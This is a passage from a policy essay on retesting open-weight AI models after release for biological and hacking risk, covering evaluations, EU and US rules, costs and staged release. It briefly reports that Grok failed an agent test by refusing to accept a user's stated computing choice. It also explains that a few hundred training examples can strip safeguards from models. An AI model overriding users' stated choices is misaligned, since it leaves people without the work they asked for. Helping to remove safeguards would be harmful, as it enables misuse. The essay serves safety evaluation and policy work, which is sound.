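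Repeating the original test on the original weights would reveal little, since the weights haven't changed. To learn more, testers have to give the model newer tools, train it further with newer methods, or examine derivatives that other people have published. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to AI models, argues for testing derivatives because a model that passed its test at release can have derivatives that would fail it, and nothing ensures that anyone tests them before use. It also argues that the gap between the tested model and the models in use grows with each generation. Its evidence concerns safeguards, which a few hundred training examples can remove. Biological capability changes less predictably, because most people who modify a model aren't trying to change that capability.

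A developer knows its model best and may own the original test questions, but it gains little from discovering that a model it has already published is dangerous. A government institute or non-profit has less reason to avoid such a finding, though it still needs funding. SecureBio has published rules for its own assessments that partly address this problem. It discloses its funding and keeps control of the methods and conclusions. Developers see each report before publication so that they can point out confidential business information.

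### Proposals and rules

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, recommended monitoring open weights for risks instead of restricting them. Casper and colleagues cite its report among several that discuss monitoring for misuse and unintended uses. Unlike monitoring after release, which can detect misuse already under way, testing can show that people could misuse a model.

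Tse and colleagues, citing a March 2026 NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, note that open models are also difficult to monitor. Instead of direct observation, they suggest studying how people misuse similar closed models, examining derivatives on public sites and sharing warnings between companies.

Tse and colleagues' joint framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should hold back a red one. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the response has to come from the wider "ecosystem", including hosting sites. Tse and colleagues don't say who would reclassify the model or how much evidence that would take.

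Their advice to retest after material changes is also weaker for models already released than it first appears. They list it under work to do before deployment, and most of the changes they name are ones a developer makes, such as new training data. The list also includes "tool-use and agent capabilities", which could be read broadly enough to cover a search tool written by someone outside the company. On a narrow reading, a company could follow the advice exactly and never retest a model it had already published.

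The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets more explicit duties after release for companies that sign it and have models that could pose large-scale risks. Throughout a model's life, signatories must run "lighter-touch" tests, which can be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify. Suggested triggers include the passage of time, the computing power used to run the model, and changes in who can use it. If these tests or other evidence, such as a serious incident, give cause for concern, the company may have to widen its assessment or repeat it in full. Companies must also consider other software that people might foreseeably integrate the model into, which includes search tools and agent scaffolds.

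CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the full assessment is required for major decisions, such as releasing a new model or making a significant update. Signatories don't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so whether a company repeats its biology tests depends largely on whether it considers the old ones out of date. The code also requires companies to review their safety procedures at least every 12 months, but this review doesn't require a new test of each model.

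People who modify a model can have duties of their own. Tse and colleagues say that a modifier counts as a provider under the EU rules if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm Latham & Watkins adds that such a provider is responsible only for its modifications. This rule suits a biology company that retrains an open model extensively and publishes the result. It works less well when a modest change becomes dangerous only when combined with somebody else's search tool, because neither person alone has made a significant change.

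| | Trigger | Who tests | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | Material changes in training, tools or form of release | The developer | Action by hosting sites and others if a released model becomes unacceptable |
| EU code, original developer | Chosen trigger points, monitoring and serious incidents | The developer | A wider or full assessment, then new safeguards if needed |
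| EU rules, modifier | A significant change to the model | The modifier | A provider's duties, limited to the change |

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, including by ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A recall could stop a developer from distributing its weights in Europe but would not remove copies from private computers.

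The United States has no comparable national duty. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that the administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He argues that publishing a model's weights shouldn't exempt the model from testing.

### What evaluators have tested so far

The US government tests some open models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished assessing the model on 8 July, 22 days after its release, and published a summary on 17 July.

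According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. CAISI could therefore have modified the model, but tested it only with its refusals in place. For biology, CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did and fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI also gave it general science tests that include some biology. CAISI used agent software to test the model on hacking and programming tasks and to see whether attackers could hijack it in a simulated office workspace, but not to test it on biology.

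CAISI's results depended on the set-up even when the weights were unmodified. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.AI recommends. An outside tester who doesn't know the developer's preferred settings can easily underestimate a model.

British and American evaluators tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, before its weights were public. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). The joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out on 23 July. It covers only hacking, and the evaluators ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

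CAISI had tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, the month of its release. For comparison, it also tested gpt-oss, about three months after OpenAI released that model. These tests gave gpt-oss new scores in hacking, programming, science and mathematics, but none for biological misuse.

| Model | When | Biology | Modified weights | Added tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
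| GLM-5.2 | Finished 22 days after release | Refusals and level of detail | None | Agent software for hacking, programming and office tasks |
| Kimi K3 | Published 4 days before the weights | None | None reported | Agent software for hacking |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Month of release | General science questions only | None reported | Agent software for hacking and programming |

These were useful early checks, but none measured how much a modified model with good tools could help with biology. They were also first assessments of new models, so they provide little evidence of how an older model's abilities grow.

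No published study seems to repeat the biology tests of gpt-oss, or of any other widely used open model, with tools that appeared after its release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* includes models from as early as 2022, but it measures which requests they refuse. Reflection ran a newer pathogen test on gpt-oss more than a year after its release, but only to compare Beam with other open models. The closest example is Rosati and colleagues' retest of the small research models from the Deep Ignorance experiment.

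*Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes a RAND test of AI agents that included three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and GLM-5.1. The newsletter's author was surprised by how good the open models had become. Grok did badly, mostly because it didn't accept that the user was happy to run the work on an ordinary processor. A person could easily have corrected this, so an agent's failure in a retest may be as hard to interpret as a failure in a test before release.

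### How quickly a result can go out of date

Z.AI's next model suggests how soon a retest might be worthwhile. *GLM-5.3*, announced in August 2026, uses the same base as GLM-5.2, so its model card attributes every improvement to further training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.AI wrote that its models' hacking ability had developed faster than it expected.

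CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same test, using somewhat different software. Its assessment was accurate for the model it tested, but within about two months of the release, that score no longer marked the limit of what the underlying model could do.

GLM-5.3 is imperfect evidence of what outsiders can do, because Z.AI had its own training data and engineers, which most people who download the weights lack. The improvement was also in hacking, where a program can check whether an attack works, which makes it easier to train a model by trial and error. Progress in laboratory biology may be much slower. But the improvement surprised Z.AI, and a developer that can't predict the effect of its own training is unlikely to predict what outsiders could achieve with further training.

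### Designing a useful retest

A retest should show how much a score has changed and why. The score at release can be too low because of what the original tester missed (e) or what people have found since (g). A tester can estimate both by running the model in several ways.

Suppose the danger threshold is 60 and the developer measured a score of 45 before release (both numbers are invented). A year later, an outside group tests the same weights.

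| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| The developer's original set-up, repeated | 45 |
| The best methods available at the time of release | 52 |
| The best methods available a year later | 63 |

The first result confirms that the outside group is running the model properly. The second suggests that e was about 7 points, and the third that g has been about 11. Their sum, about 18, exceeds the original safety margin of 15. A group that ran only the third test would learn that the margin had been too small, but it wouldn't know whether the developer should put more effort into elicitation next time or leave a wider margin for later progress.

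These are still estimates, because a better method might raise either score. The tester also has to make sure the questions haven't leaked. The original weights can't have learned from anything published after training ended, but a search tool might find the answers online, and someone might have trained a derivative model on them. New questions avoid this problem but make the comparison with the old score less exact. The best compromise is probably to write two equally difficult sets before release and keep one private for the retest.

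### Cost and who should bear it

A large company or a government can afford to test one model carefully, but not all of that model's derivatives, and Casper and colleagues treat evaluating thousands of models as an open technical problem. Many derivatives don't need a full test, however. In its early months, GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page listed 37 compressed versions and only three fine-tuned ones. Compression rarely makes a model more capable, so a tester could start with the three fine-tuned versions, although some derivatives don't name their parent model and so may not be listed.

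Evaluators could also use a quick test to decide which models need a full one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has 1,000 derivatives and ten are much better at biology. A full test costs $50,000 and a quick one $50. If the quick test catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others, about 59 models will need the full test. Both rounds of testing will cost about $3 million in total, compared with $50 million for testing every model in full. But the evaluators will miss one dangerous derivative, which is enough for an attacker.

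Another way to save money is to predict most of a model's scores from a few. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports how well this worked for models that were new at the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the median error in predicting the remaining scores was 12 points with one known score and 3.7 points with ten. For GPT-4.1, the error fell from 7.3 to 2.4 points. But the method relies on patterns among existing models, and a derivative trained specifically on biology would not fit them. The method is therefore better for deciding which ordinary models to skip testing than for finding unusual ones.

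A developer may earn little from a free model, so an open-ended duty to pay for testing could also be unfair, and could discourage small companies and universities from publishing at all. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that regulators should establish how much information a test must provide, then look for the least burdensome test that provides it. The EU code allows smaller companies to comply in simplified ways.

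Tse and colleagues propose less testing for models well below the frontier, to reduce the burden. That is sensible for most risks, but an old model can still be good enough for a dangerous task, as gpt-oss-120b's score on the pathogen test suggests. It would be better to base the amount of testing on how close the model came to a fixed danger threshold and whether a stronger open model had become just as easy to run.

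Public money seems the best way to fund retesting for models that need it. The results are useful to every developer and to public health agencies, and the original developer may have lost interest or closed down by then. Developers could contribute by handing over their original test setup and records when they publish the weights, which would take little effort.

### If nobody can recall the weights

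The main objection to testing a model again after release is that nobody can recall published weights, so a bad result changes nothing. This objection holds only if nothing short of recall would help.

The first premise is largely correct, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that nobody can ensure every copy receives a safety update either. Closed models, by contrast, can be withdrawn after release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a recent case. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, which would have been impossible if people had already downloaded them.

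But access is a matter of degree. MacCarthy argues that most people get open models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that governments can regulate both. He compares this to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns. He also quotes the opposing view of the reporter Tony Peng, who says a US ban would stop only legitimate American users because weights spread around the world in minutes.

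Which of them is right depends partly on the model's size. Hugging Face lists GLM-5.3 at 753 billion parameters. Even stored at one byte each, these would fill about ten graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each, so many users would have to rent computing power from a company that could refuse them. Gpt-oss-120b needs only one such processor, so a user could run it on an office machine that no cloud company controls. Peng's objection is therefore stronger for smaller models.

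The value of retesting also depends on how early it happens. People may have downloaded a popular model hundreds of thousands of times before anyone retests it, while a new derivative may have only a few dozen copies. Removing a derivative in its first week could keep it from most of the people who would have used it, so testing notable derivatives soon after their release may be more useful than testing the original every year.

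### Responses that don't require a recall

The second premise is much weaker than the first, because the weights are only one part of a dangerous system. If a retest shows that an online search service or hosted biology tool accounts for most of the gain, its owner can restrict it or check who uses it. This won't work for a tool that people can download and run themselves.

A developer can also respond to a bad result by changing its next release, which is the most dependable use of that result. Retests of several models would give developers measurements of g, which they could use instead of guesses to set safety margins. Suppose three older models had each gained between 8 and 15 points in their first year. A developer whose new model was 10 points below the danger threshold would have good reason to wait. The retests would be useful for that decision even though they came too late for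 the three older models.

The UK AI Security Institute suggests a developer could replace a harmful model with a safer version to make the old one obsolete sooner. This should work for ordinary users, who generally want the newest model, and would reduce the number of new derivatives of the harmful one. Someone planning an attack has no reason to switch unless the replacement is also better for that purpose.

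Other defences don't involve AI companies. Firms that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous sequences, and Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks among the measures that make a society more resilient. These checks work the same way whichever model a customer has used. Firms could use a retest to learn whether open models had become better at helping people evade the checks, which SecureBio already tests for in some closed models. Health agencies could use similar information when deciding how much to spend on detecting outbreaks and stockpiling treatments.

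Agencies have limited budgets, and evidence that a freely available model has crossed a danger threshold could persuade them to act this year instead of in five years. Retesting could therefore help even with measures that governments should take anyway, such as DNA screening, which is worthwhile even if AI adds no risk. The benefit depends on how much time passes between the test result and an attempted attack. Updating a screening system might take weeks, while building public health capacity can take years, so a late retest would help screening more than public health capacity.

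The objection is therefore right about existing copies, but testing them is still useful. The objection does expose a weakness in the current proposals, which are more specific about when to test than about how to respond to the results. A hosting site that received a bad result today would have to decide for itself whether to remove the model and its derivatives. If the site, the developer and the relevant agencies agreed on their responses before release, they could act while the result was still useful.

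### Publishing the results

Publishing a bad result can itself be dangerous. An attacker could learn what to download from a report that names an old model, a new search tool and the task they can now complete together. Software researchers face a similar problem, and often wait for the maker to fix a flaw before describing it in public. The developer of a closed model can fix the problem before the result is published, but a problem with open weights may never be fixed, so waiting could mean keeping the result secret indefinitely.

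If evaluators keep a dangerous combination secret, other developers can't learn from the result and outsiders can't check whether the test was any good. The evaluators could instead publish the overall change in score and the general type of addition responsible, and give the exact combination only to those who can act on it, such as hosting sites and DNA companies. SecureBio's rules call for enough detail about tools, scaffolds and settings for readers to interpret a result. That is a good rule for most assessments, but a retest that finds a dangerous combination may need an exception.

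### Staged release and GLM-5.3

Developers can avoid some of these problems by doing more of the testing before they publish the weights. In a staged release, a company first gives access to a small group, then offers the model more widely through its own servers, and publishes the weights only if nothing worrying happens. Until then, it can still change its mind. The EU code lists this kind of phased access as a possible safeguard, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes.

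In the best-known recent case, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners could use the model at first, in controlled environments. Z.AI released the weights after two weeks of evaluation with those partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article contrasts this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open models with such strong hacking skills.

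Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Concordia AI and Z.AI later used the case as an example in their joint framework, so neither is a neutral judge of how well it went. Still, the delay set a useful precedent in an industry where companies compete to publish first.

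The delay had a clear purpose in cybersecurity. Z.AI set up a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and programmers can fix many such flaws in days or weeks. Biology has no equivalent quick fix, and two weeks' notice wouldn't give a health agency time to develop a vaccine. The GLM-5.3 model card also lists no test of biological misuse. For biology, a staged release is useful mainly for what the developer can learn during it.

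How much a developer learns depends on how long the stage lasts and what people can do with the model. Users of a hosted model can connect it to new search tools and scaffolds, and the company can see how much these help, but users usually can't retrain the model freely or merge it with others. Two weeks is also much shorter than the months outsiders can take to build good software for a new model. In the 11 days between Kimi K3's announcement and the release of its weights, two government institutes completed only a selection of hacking tests.

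A developer could keep a model on its own servers for a year before publishing the weights. It would have a year's evidence about search tools and scaffolds, and rival open models would probably have reduced the marginal risk of the release. But researchers and small companies would get an older model, and the developer might lose users to rivals who published sooner. The developer would still have to do its own worst-case fine-tuning just before publication, using the best training methods and teacher models available by then.
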